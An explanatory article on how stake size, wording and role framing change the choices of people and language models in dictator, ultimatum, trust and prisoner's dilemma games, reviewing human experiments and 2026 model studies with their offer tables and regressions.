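# How stake size and framing change language models' choices in economic games

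## What are the games, and what does it mean to change the stakes or the framing?

An economic game is a small decision problem in which two or more players make choices that determine how much money each receives. Economists and psychologists have long run these games with people, mostly for no more than a few hours' wages, to measure social preferences. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) defines these as the way people rank different allocations of material payoffs among themselves and others. Researchers also run the games with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing the rules in a prompt and recording the answer. Some want to find out whether models could stand in for human participants, and others want to know how a model will behave once people let it bargain or decide on their behalf. Both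 groups want results that apply beyond the game in the prompt.

### The four games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money, say $100, to give to a second player, who has no say. If the dictator gives $30, the offer share is 30%. In a one-shot game, where the two players never deal with each other again, a purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. A gift therefore suggests a motive other than self-interest, as Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) point out in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. The gift alone does not show whether that motive is concern for the other player, a norm of sharing or a wish to look decent.

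In the ultimatum game the second player has a veto. A proposer offers, say, $2 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets $8 and the responder $2; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The standard prediction comes from reasoning backwards. A responder who cares only about money prefers even $1 to nothing and accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount. Economists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's plan is the best one at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. People do not behave this way: proposers typically share 40 to 50%, according to the experiments that Araujo and Uhlig (2026) review in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*

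Refusals measure how much a responder will pay to punish a division that seems unfair. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer may be generous or may just fear refusal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, separate the two motives by having the same models play both games. The recipient can't refuse a dictator's division, so a player who wants money and thinks strategically should give no less as a proposer than as a dictator.

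In the trust game, players can also increase the total amount of money. In the 1995 version that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds for language models, a sender holds $10 and sends any part of it to a returner. The experimenter triples the transfer, and the returner decides how much to send back. If the sender sends $4, the returner receives $12. If she then sends back $6, the sender finishes with $12 and the returner with $6. A self-interested returner would keep all $12, so a self-interested sender who expects this sends nothing, and no money is tripled. Researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, although sending is also a gamble, so the amount sent depends partly on the sender's attitude to risk.

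In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, but the version that is easiest to scale uses money. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, gave each player X yen to keep or send to a partner, and doubled whatever a player sent. If both send, each ends with 2X. If both keep, each ends with X. If only one sends, the sender ends with 0 and the other player ends with 3X, the original X plus the doubled gift. For endowments of 100 and 400 yen, one player's payoffs are as follows.

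| | X = 100, partner sends | X = 100, partner keeps | X = 400, partner sends | X = 400, partner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player sends | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Player keeps | 300 | 100 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Gain from keeping | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

A player gains X by keeping rather than sending, whatever the partner does. Two self-interested players therefore both keep and finish with X each, although they would have finished with 2X each if both had sent. Sending counts as cooperation and keeping as defection, and the cooperation rate is the fraction of decisions in which a player cooperates. Researchers use it to measure willingness to forgo a private gain for a joint one.

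All this applies to a single round. In a repeated game, the same partners meet for several rounds, so a player can respond to a partner's defection in a later round. Cooperating can then be the better choice even for a selfish player, if the players don't know which round will be the last. A cooperation rate from ten rounds with one partner therefore measures something different from a rate from a single encounter.

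### What multiplying the payoffs should do

Going from X = 100 to X = 400 multiplies every payoff by four. This is payoff scaling, and λ (lambda) stands for the multiplier. If the payoffs are utilities, numbers that already capture everything a player cares about, the standard prediction is that scaling them will not change players' choices. This prediction is called scale invariance. If u is the old utility and u' = λu is the new one, with λ above 0, then any option that had a higher expected utility than another still does. Each player's preferences therefore stay the same, even between gambles. So do each player's best replies to the other and the equilibria, which are combinations of mutual best replies. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, describe the result as the same game written in different units.

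It is not a prediction about selfish players only. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to models. A player who receives x while the other receives y has utility

- x − α(y − x) when the player has less than the other,
- x − β(x − y) when the player has at least as much.

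Here α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Multiplying x and y by λ multiplies the whole expression by λ, so a taste for fairness does not by itself break scale invariance. For example, suppose an ultimatum responder is offered a share s, below one half, of a pie of size M. Accepting yields sM − α(1 − 2s)M and refusing yields 0, so the responder accepts when s is at least α/(1 + 2α), which does not depend on M. With the typical human estimates of α that the paper cites, 0.6 to 1.0, the smallest acceptable share lies between about 27% and 33%, whether the pie is ten dollars or ten thousand.

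The trouble is that money is not utility. Han and colleagues spell out the condition: the prediction binds an agent only if the stated payoffs are its whole utility and its choices do not depend on the numerical form of those payoffs. People can fail the first part for perfectly good reasons. Imagine someone for whom having acted decently is worth 200 yen. In the exchange game, sending costs her 100 yen when X = 100 and 400 yen when X = 400, so she sends in the small game and keeps in the large one, and there is no inconsistency in that. (The "moral bargain hunters" of Yamagishi and colleagues' title are people of roughly this kind.)

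A proposer's wealth also affects how she responds to larger stakes. A proposer might own $1,000, value money by the logarithm of her total wealth, and think that an offer of 10% has a 70% chance of acceptance while an even split is certain to be accepted. With $10 on the table, she prefers to offer 10%, which brings her $6.30 on average instead of a sure $5. With $10,000 on the table, she prefers a sure $5,000 to a 70% chance of $9,000 and a 30% chance of nothing. Her offer rises from 10% to 50% even though her preferences haven't changed. Some experiments have used stakes large enough that this effect should appear. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* describes an Indian ultimatum experiment whose largest pie, 20,000 rupees, was a little over an average year's income in the area.

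Wealth alone cannot justify sending money in the prisoner's dilemma, though. Keeping it leaves a player with more money whatever the partner does, so anyone who cares only about their own money keeps it, rich or poor. A language model also has no wealth to compare $10,000 with, unless it is advising a person or playing the part of one. Polachek and colleagues supply this wealth in the prompt by telling each model that it has either 0 or 493 rupees before the game starts.

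Rounding can also complicate comparisons between stakes. If offers must be whole dollars, the smallest positive offer is 10% of a $10 pie and 0.01% of a $10,000 pie, so a perfectly selfish proposer's offer share falls a thousandfold even if the proposer is equally selfish in both games. Strict payoff scaling would increase the smallest unit in proportion to the pie. With small pies, rounding affects fair players too. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* uses whole-number offers from pools of 2 to 10, so players can't split the odd-numbered pools evenly.

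### Other things an experimenter can change

The amount is only one of several things that vary between experiments.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | divide $10 | divide $10,000 |
| Unit | 1 dollar | 100 cents |
| Story | two suspects under interrogation | two firms deciding whether to share patents |
| Action labels | "keep" and "send" | "A" and "B" |
| Role | proposer | responder |
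| Opponent | a person | another AI model |
| Persona instruction | "You are cooperative." | "You are selfish." |

The value of a stake depends on both the number and the unit. One dollar is worth the same as 100 cents, and 100 dollars is worth more than 100 rupees. An experimenter who multiplies the number but keeps the unit fixed changes the value and the digits together, and so cannot tell which of them a model responded to.

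Framing covers the words around a game, such as its name, its story and the labels on the actions. If the payoffs stay fixed, a player who cares only about payoffs should ignore the framing. Changing the opponent can give even that player a reason to choose differently. In an ultimatum game, a proposer who expects machines to accept less than people has good reason to offer them less, even if the payoffs are identical. For models, role can also mean whether the model acts for itself or advises someone else. Araujo and Uhlig vary whether the model divides its own $10 or advises a user who has $10 to divide. A persona instruction is a line in the prompt that tells the model what kind of player to be. A model that turns stingy after reading "You are selfish" is following an instruction rather than being inconsistent.

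Some changes that look like rewording alter the game itself. In one dictator prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the dictator gives up $x and the other player receives $4x. Each dollar given up provides the other player with four dollars instead of one, so anyone who cares about the other player at all has a reason to give more.

Changing the framing without changing the game is hardest when the new framing is a story. Chan and colleagues asked paid online workers and a version of GPT-3 to write everyday scenarios with the structure of particular games, and only 34% of the model-written prisoner's dilemmas passed the workers' checks. The checks were also unreliable, with a false-positive rate as high as 0.85 for that game. In the standard ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The researchers could not find convincing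 reasons for the proposer to lose the money too, so in their version the proposer keeps it. If a model behaves differently under a new story, the first thing to check is therefore whether the story still describes the same game.

### How a language model becomes a player

The researcher writes the rules into a prompt and asks for a decision in a form that a program can read. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* asks for a single integer, the number of dollars to give away. Araujo and Uhlig ask for a short rationale and two amounts, one to keep and one to distribute, and discard replies where the amounts do not add up to the total.

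Researchers usually put the same prompt to a model many times, because its answer can vary. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely one. Each repetition usually starts in a fresh context, so that no answer can influence another. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions for each combination of model, amount and player types, and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. Polachek and colleagues ran 150 repetitions for each condition in their dictator and ultimatum study.

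These repetitions are draws from one distribution. A hundred and fifty answers give a precise estimate of one model's average under one prompt, which is much less information than 150 human participants would provide. Even if the confidence interval around that average is narrow, the average may differ under another wording.

In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) put three prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes into a single query, to imitate the human experiment in which every participant saw all the stakes. This design allows order effects, where choices change because of the sequence of the amounts rather than their size. In earlier trials, the models misread the payoffs implied by the instructions, so the researchers included the payoff matrix in the prompt. In studies without such a check, an odd choice may mean that the model failed to work out the payoffs.

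Studies also differ in how they handle replies that a program can't read. Han and colleagues ask again up to twice, then record a defection, which can lower the cooperation rate but not raise it. Dropping unreadable replies is more common, but its effect is harder to predict. In the 2026 study by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave 1,220 usable ultimatum offers in 1,500 queries. If the unusable replies cluster at particular stakes, dropping them can shift the averages there.

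### Stated stakes and paid stakes

The prompts in that 2026 study copy the instructions given to human players, including the statement that all earnings "will be paid to you, in cash, in private". But the model isn't paid, whether a responder accepts or refuses. The amounts in nearly all of these experiments are stated stakes, meaning sums named in the prompt that the model neither receives nor forfeits.

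The nearest comparison to a model's play is unpaid play by people, and payment can change what people choose. In an online experiment by Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), reported in *Economic Games on the Internet*, dictators gave away 43.8% when they played only for points and 33.2% when they played for up to a dollar, but payment made little or no difference to ultimatum offers and trust transfers. *HumanStudy-Bench* includes paid and unpaid dictator conditions from a 1994 experiment but runs both without payment, so any difference between a model's answers in the two conditions can come only from how they are described.

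Even people who aren't paid in an experiment have earned and spent money, so they can imagine what $10,000 would mean to them. A model has only the text of the prompt and whatever associations with such amounts it learned in training. Stated stakes are therefore a poor substitute for paid ones if the aim is to simulate people. This matters less if the aim is to predict what a deployed model will do, because even when a model bargains with a user's real savings, the amounts still reach the model only as numbers in a text.

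Changing the stakes or framing of a game tests whether a model's choices in one version predict its choices in another. Suppose a firm finds that a model shares evenly when splitting $100 with an anonymous player, then uses it for $10,000 contracts with named suppliers. If the model's choices depended only on the structure of the payoffs, one test would be enough for every rescaled or reworded version of the same game. If they also depend on the size of the numbers, the story or the name of the role, the even split reflects the test prompt as much as the model.

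## How do people respond when stakes or framings change?

People playing for real money also respond to more than the structure of the payoffs. How strongly other factors affect their choices depends on the game, whether they see one stake size or several, and how the options are labeled.

### Larger pies in the ultimatum and dictator games

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertac and colleagues, 2011) tested stakes as large as a year's income in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made this affordable. The 916 participants played the ultimatum game for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, which Polachek and colleagues convert into 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes grew, proposers offered a smaller share but a larger sum, and responders became less likely to reject a given share. A summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*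 (2015), reports that responders rejected one offer in 24 at the largest stakes and more than a quarter of offers at the second-largest, worth about a month's income.

Responders understandably reject fewer offers as the stakes rise, because turning down 10% of the pie costs them about ten minutes' wages at the smallest stake and 160 hours' wages at the largest. The fall in rejections is evidence against the Fehr–Schmidt model, which predicts no such change, at least if one treats rupees as utilities.

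The proposers' offers are harder to generalise from, because the researchers needed low offers to study rejections and wrote the instructions to get them. Proposers read the standard argument for offering the minimum, and their average offer was 19% of the pie, less than half of what proposers usually offer. Perhaps offers would have fallen as stakes rose under neutral instructions too, but this experiment can't show whether they would. There were also only 24 offers at the top stake, so the single rejection is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as about 21%.

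Andersen and colleagues also let some participants earn money before the game, 493 rupees on average, and found no significant effect on their decisions. This is a weak test of whether wealth matters, because 493 rupees is small compared with a pie of 20,000.

Yamagishi and colleagues review several other high-stakes experiments, whose results match the Indian one more closely for responders than for proposers. In the Slovak Republic, where the largest pie was 1,500 crowns and the average monthly income 5,500, the average offer hardly changed as stakes rose, while rejections of unfair offers fell significantly. An Indonesian experiment with a pie worth three months' income gave a similar result. One explanation for the steady offers is that a larger pie pushes them down and up roughly equally, because a generous share is more expensive but a rejection also costs the proposer more.

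If that is right, stakes should matter more in the dictator game, where nobody can reject an offer. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) tested this by pooling 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. It excluded experiments with hypothetical money. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, which here is the average share offered at low stakes minus the average share offered at high stakes, divided by the standard deviation of the offers. A positive d means people offered a larger share when the stakes were small.

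For ultimatum offers, d was 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14, so on average the stakes made practically no difference. For dictator gifts, d was 0.145, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.27. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a drop of about three points. This is a small but noticeable change, since dictators give 28.3% on average, according to an earlier review that Larney and colleagues cite. The evidence that dictators respond more than proposers is weak, because the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

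The effect could be larger than the average across these papers when stakes increase by a much larger multiple. The median experiment multiplied the stakes by 10 in the ultimatum game and by only 4.5 in the dictator game. Larney and colleagues therefore checked whether d rose with the multiple. It hardly rose in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, their fitted line rises by 0.24 for every tenfold increase in the multiple, giving a d of about 0.2 when stakes grow tenfold and 0.44 when they grow a hundredfold.

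I would not lean on the hundredfold figure, one might say, and the table of studies gives the reason.

Both hundredfold comparisons come from a single experiment in Bangladesh, with about 45 people in each. The effect size d was 1.10, the largest in the collection, when dictators gave from their own money, and −0.10 when they took from the other player's. Larney and colleagues warn that small samples make such results unreliable, and note that this experiment had only 21 participants in each high-stakes condition. In their analysis, the Indian ultimatum experiment has a d of 0.27, with an interval that includes zero.

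### Larger stakes in games of trust and cooperation

Yamagishi and colleagues also describe a trust game that Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson ran in Bangladesh in 2005, with stakes from 40 to 1,000 taka, the largest worth about 18 days of average income. Senders trusted significantly less as the stakes rose, but returners did not become less trustworthy. Caution about risk may explain this difference better than greed, because only senders risk money on the other player, and greed should have made returners keep more too.

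In the prisoner's dilemma, the clearest stake effect comes from Yamagishi and colleagues' second experiment, with 162 Japanese students. Each student played the keep-or-send game 30 times, ten times each for 100, 200 and 400 yen, in random order. They had a new partner each time and didn't learn any results between games. They cooperated in 45% of games overall, and much less often when the stakes were higher. Polachek and colleagues compared the 100-yen and 400-yen choices in these data and found a gap almost 23 times its standard error (z = 22.76). If they counted each of the 1,620 choices at each stake separately, the gap was roughly 40 percentage points.

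Most earlier experiments showed each participant only one amount and compared different people, and most found little or no effect of stakes. Exceptions include a 1968 experiment with 216 people in which larger stakes went with more defection. Yamagishi and colleagues did not run a comparison between people who each saw a single amount, so the contrast between the two designs comes from comparing separate studies.

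Still, it counts against the idea that acting decently is worth a fixed sum to people. Someone with a fixed sum in mind would cooperate less at 400 yen than at 100, even if she saw only one of the two amounts. The absolute sums also seem to matter little. In another of the experiments, Tokyo residents played for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen, three to four times as much as the students. Those aged 20 to 24 cooperated 47% of the time, almost the same rate as the students. Whether people consider a sum small enough to give up apparently depends on the other sums they have seen.

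Many of the people who took the bargain were not otherwise cooperative. In a separate game, the Tokyo residents decided once how much of 1,000 yen to send, and 151 of them sent nothing. In the game with several stakes, those 151 people cooperated 71.5% of the time at 300 yen, 49% at 800 and 24.5% at 1,500. The 40 people who had sent the full 1,000 yen cooperated at least 82.5% of the time at every stake.

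Yamagishi and colleagues ruled out another possible explanation, that people use small games to test whether strangers will cooperate because a betrayal there costs little. In one version of their game, one player decided after learning that the other had cooperated, and so ran no risk. These players still cooperated less as the stakes rose. The researchers concede that seeing several amounts may have made participants aware that they were being studied, which could have encouraged them to look good when it cost them little.

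Television game shows offer much larger sums, but they don't assign the stakes at random. In the American show "Friend or Foe?", two contestants choose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. According to Polachek and colleagues, the economist John List concluded in 2006 that the stakes did "not have an important effect on play", although women, white contestants and older contestants cooperated more than others. Darai and Grätz (2010) and Van den Assem, Van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the British show "Golden Balls", and both found that contestants cooperated less when jackpots were larger. Its jackpots reached the equivalent of $175,000, compared with $16,000 in the American show. According to Yamagishi and colleagues, cooperation fell as jackpots grew through the lower half of the range, then levelled off.

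The games on these shows are similar to the prisoner's dilemma but not identical. If a contestant's partner tries to take everything, she gets nothing whatever she does, so cooperating costs her nothing, whereas in the keep-or-send game it always costs the player X. Contestants also choose in front of an audience, and they may have watched enough episodes to know whether their own jackpot is a large one. So we can't tell from the conflicting results whether jackpot size or some other feature of the shows is responsible.

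### Names, labels and extra options

Renaming a game can change how much people cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma, called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". People cooperated more in the "Community Game", and the name predicted their choices better than their reputations did.

Capraro and Vanzo (2019) argue in *The power of moral words* that the name may have changed only people's beliefs about their partner, not their preferences. Many people are willing to cooperate if they expect their partner to, and "Community Game" may lead them to expect it. A 2012 experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues supports this explanation, because the effect of the name disappeared when the players moved one after the other.

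Capraro and Vanzo gave online participants an all-or-nothing dictator game, in which the dictator alone decided who got the whole $0.50. The instructions differed only in the verb. Some dictators chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", and the remaining groups saw "take", "demand", "donate" or "boost". The researchers excluded anyone who could not say which option paid whom, which left 567 people. Of those who saw "boost", 5.0% let the recipient have the money, compared with 29.5% of those who saw "steal".

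The recipient had no decision to make, so beliefs about the recipient's behaviour can't explain the gap, but moral judgement may. Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 other people to rate how right or wrong each action was, and calculated how much higher the generous option scored than the selfish one under each verb. That difference predicted how often dictators in the first experiment were generous. People apparently see it as a duty not to "steal" 50 cents, but see little wrong with declining to "boost" a stranger.

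Most of the effect comes from the word "steal", which produced significantly more generosity than each of the other five verbs. Among the ten possible pairs of those five, only "boost" and "take" and "boost" and "demand" differed at the 5% level. Earlier comparisons of giving and taking also had mixed results, and many of them changed both the verb and who held the money at the start.

Labels affect choices in other games too. Capraro and Vanzo cite an ultimatum experiment in which responders were less likely to reject an offer when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment". Some people anticipate such effects. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) let the recipients in the all-or-nothing game pick the verb that the dictator would see. Recipients picked "steal" more often than chance would predict, and those who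 picked it were more likely to expect the money than those who picked "boost".

Adding an option is a different kind of change because it alters the game itself. List (2007) was among the first to find that dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. Suppose a dictator would give $1 when the lowest gift is zero. If she cares only about the final amounts, a new option to take $1 might lead her to take it, but it gives her no reason to switch to giving nothing, which she could already do. Some of the fall in giving may come from people who prefer to take. But if people who would have given start giving nothing, it is probably because giving nothing no longer looks like the meanest choice.

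### Comparing money with words

Capraro and Vanzo report their label effects as differences in log odds. Converting these to approximate values of d with a standard formula puts them on the same scale as the pooled stake effects from Larney and colleagues.

| Change | Decision | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stakes | Share offered in the ultimatum game | 0.02 |
| Larger stakes | Share given in the dictator game | 0.15 |
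| "Take" becomes "steal" | Whether to let the recipient have $0.50 | 0.46 |
| "Boost" becomes "steal" | Whether to let the recipient have $0.50 | 1.14 |

The comparison somewhat favors framing over stakes. The stake figures are averages across many experiments, most with modest increases, while "boost" and "steal" are the two most extreme of six verbs in one experiment. The 1.14 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.7, but even its lower end is about four times the pooled effect of stakes on dictators.

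Stake size can affect choices more than wording does when people see several amounts. In the student experiment, the gap between 100 and 400 yen was roughly 40 points, larger than the 24.5-point gap between "boost" and "steal". Wording had the larger effect in experiments where each person saw a single amount and had nothing to compare it with.

Whether a language model responds to stakes "like a human" therefore depends on which human experiment it is compared with. A model that offers the same share of $10 and $10,000 in the ultimatum game resembles the average of the pooled studies but differs from the Indian villagers. The Japanese students are the natural comparison for a model that sees three amounts in a single prompt. If each amount appears in a fresh prompt, the better comparison is with people who saw only one amount, whose choices usually varied little with its size.

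## Do language models share less when there is more money to divide?

Some models share less when there is more money to divide, some share more, and many go up and down with no clear trend. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, by Polachek and colleagues and by Araujo and Uhlig, which both put only one amount in each prompt. Their main findings seem to conflict. Polachek and colleagues report that only one of ten models made steadily lower offers as the stakes rose, whereas Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move closer to self-interested play.

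### Ten models and the Indian instructions

Polachek and colleagues based their design on Andersen and colleagues' village experiment. They kept its four amounts of money and added a fifth, 200,000 rupees, partly because the dollar value of 20,000 rupees had fallen from $410 to about $239. Each model played the proposer in the ultimatum game and the dictator in the dictator game, at all five amounts and both levels of stated wealth, for a total of 1,500 queries per model in each game. The researchers prompted each model to respond "as if you are human" and to reply with only a number.

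The table shows mean ultimatum offers as percentages of the pie. The last column covers only the four pies that people also played for.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Average to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 38 |
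| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 23 |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2 |

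(The labels GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 may be wrong, because the paper's own list of model versions gives identifiers for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 instead.)

Opus 4.1's average offer of 20% is almost the same as the villagers' 19%, but the model's offers fell from 37% of 200 rupees to 8% of 2,000, while the villagers' fell from 17% to 14%. The human average also gives the most weight to the smallest pie, which accounts for 201 of the 458 offers. If each pie counted equally, as it does for most of the models, the villagers' average would be 17%.

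Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only model whose offers, as a share of the pie, fell at every step. Much of this decline comes from rounding, since one rupee is 5% of the smallest pie but only 0.5% of the next. In the four pies that people played for, its average offers were worth roughly 1, 3, 6 and 20 rupees, while the villagers' average offer rose from about 5 rupees to about 2,400.

GPT-5.1 arguably resembles the villagers more. Its offers also fell at every step from 20 to 20,000 rupees, though they started much higher and fell by only 8 points, compared with 12 for the villagers. The paper does not count it among the models whose offers fell steadily, because its offers rose again at 200,000 rupees, an amount no villager played for.

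Polachek and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's offers against the logarithm of the stake, using a Tobit regression because offers can't fall below zero. For the villagers, the line falls by about 4.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the stake. The lines for six of the ten models also fall significantly, but by at most about 2.3 points.

A straight line can be a poor summary of how offers change with the stake, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers rose from 8.5% of 20 rupees to 39% of 200, then fell to 10% of 200,000. Its slope is zero to three decimal places, so the slope alone would suggest that stake size had no effect.

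### How the instructions and stated wealth changed the offers

The prompts include Andersen and colleagues' advice that a proposer earns most by offering the minimum, so the offers don't measure how generous the models are by default. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee, which may reflect a preference for money, a belief that responders will accept anything, or just compliance with the advice. Its written reasoning in the published examples repeatedly mentions what the instructions recommend.

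High offers are easier to interpret because they went against the prompt's advice. GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average even though the prompt did not encourage it to share.

The villagers heard the same argument, so the comparison with people is fair to that extent. But developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model may treat the argument as a request where a villager would treat it as an explanation. The argument is the same at every stake, so it can't by itself explain why offers change with the amount. It could still make offers less stable if a model is nearly indifferent between an even split and the recommended minimum, because a small change in the prompt could then change its choice.

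A second version of the ultimatum prompt makes only a small change, repeating the instruction to respond as a human just before asking for the answer. In the regressions, this raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered them by about 7 for Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, the villagers' offers differed by only 12 points between the smallest and largest stakes.

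The repeated sentence also changed how some models responded to stakes. Under the original prompt, Opus 4.1's fitted line fell almost exactly as steeply as the villagers'. With the repeated sentence, the line was about a tenth as steep. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies to the prompt with the repeated sentence, regardless of the size of the pie or the model's stated wealth.

Wealth also affected the models' offers, although it had not affected the villagers'. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine of the ten models, by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.5. This may be because a proposer with savings can better afford a rejection. If so, the effect should be largest for small pies and fade as the pie grows to many times the savings. The regressions estimate a single wealth effect across all pie sizes,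 so they don't show whether it fades.

### Half the models gave more when nobody could refuse

Only five of the ten models generally passed the test of strategic thinking, which was to offer at least as much when proposing as they gave when acting as dictators. These were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. (A column heading in the paper's summary table reverses the comparison, but the averages agree with the text.) DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook prediction, giving almost nothing as a dictator and a little more as a proposer.

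The other five models usually gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave between 48% and 50% at every stake as dictator, but offered only 17% to 32% when the other player could refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the two games. Another possible explanation is the difference in prompts. Both contain advice to give as little as possible, but the ultimatum prompt includes a longer argument for doing so because it has to explain why a responder would accept. A model persuaded by the longer argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood that the responder could refuse. Testing both games with neutral instructions could separate these explanations.

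Giving did not rise or fall steadily with the stakes in the dictator game either, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 39% of 200, 13% of 2,000, 27% of 20,000 and 47% of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave half of the two smallest amounts, exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees in all 300 replies, and half of 200,000.

At 20,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave 35% on average, but that may not have been a typical gift. The average and its standard error match a pattern in which the model gave 50% in half of its replies and 20% in the other half. If so, its stated wealth may have determined which amount it gave, since each wealth level accounted for half of the replies.

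These results are hard to explain by any motive. A preference for fairness or for money might keep the share constant, or make it rise or fall with the stake, but neither explains sharing half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000.

### Who the model plays for, and against whom

Araujo and Uhlig used much shorter prompts and gave the models no advice about what to offer. Six models divided $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in the ultimatum game. A model either had the money itself or advised a user who had it, and the responder was either a person or another AI model. The effect of stakes depended heavily on which of these four combinations was used.

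Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pie for GPT-5 mini to 68% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The others averaged 23% for Gemma 3 27B, 33% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 44% for Llama 3.3 70B and 62% for Mistral 7B. The high averages include offers of well over half, which Araujo and Uhlig call the "altruistic mode".

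With all four combinations pooled, four of the models offered a smaller share as the amount rose. The share fell by 13 percentage points per tenfold increase for the small Llama, 9 for the large one, and about 5 each for DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by about 6 points. The claim that models usually become more self-interested when more money is at stake is based on these results.

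But for most of the models, the amount alone explains little of the variation in offers. R², the fraction of that variation a regression accounts for, was between 0.00 and 0.09 for five of the six models and 0.37 for the small Llama. When Araujo and Uhlig let the effect of the amount differ between the four combinations, R² rose to 0.94 for DeepSeek, 0.89 for Gemma and about 0.85 for both Llamas.

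The full regression represents the amount of money as A = log₁₀(dollars) − 1, which is 0 for $10, 1 for $100, 2 for $1,000 and 3 for $10,000. When DeepSeek plays for itself against another AI, its fitted offer share is 54 − 16A, which gives 54% of $10, 38% of $100, 22% of $1,000 and 6% of $10,000. Other combinations of player and opponent add terms to the level at $10 and to the slope. For example, when Gemma advises a person who faces an AI, the level is 50 − 51 = −1 and the slope is −15 + 44 = 29, so the fitted share at $10,000 is −1 + 3 × 29 = 86%.

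The next table gives the fitted offer shares at $10 and $10,000 for three of the models.

| Who has the money, and who responds | DeepSeek 32B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, facing an AI | 54% → 6% | 50% → 5% | 92% → 107% |
| The model, facing a person | 50% → 50% | 11% → 29% | 113% → 32% |
| A user, facing an AI | 10% → 10% | −1% → 86% | 7% → −2% |
| A user, facing a person | 49% → 46% | −2% → 7% | 1% → 34% |

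Shares below 0% or above 100% are impossible, and appear only because the regression fits a straight line to the answers. The lines may also make sudden changes look gradual. If DeepSeek offered another AI half of $10 and $100 but 10% of $1,000 and $10,000, the best-fitting line would be 54 − 16A, even though the offer changed only once, between $100 and $1,000.

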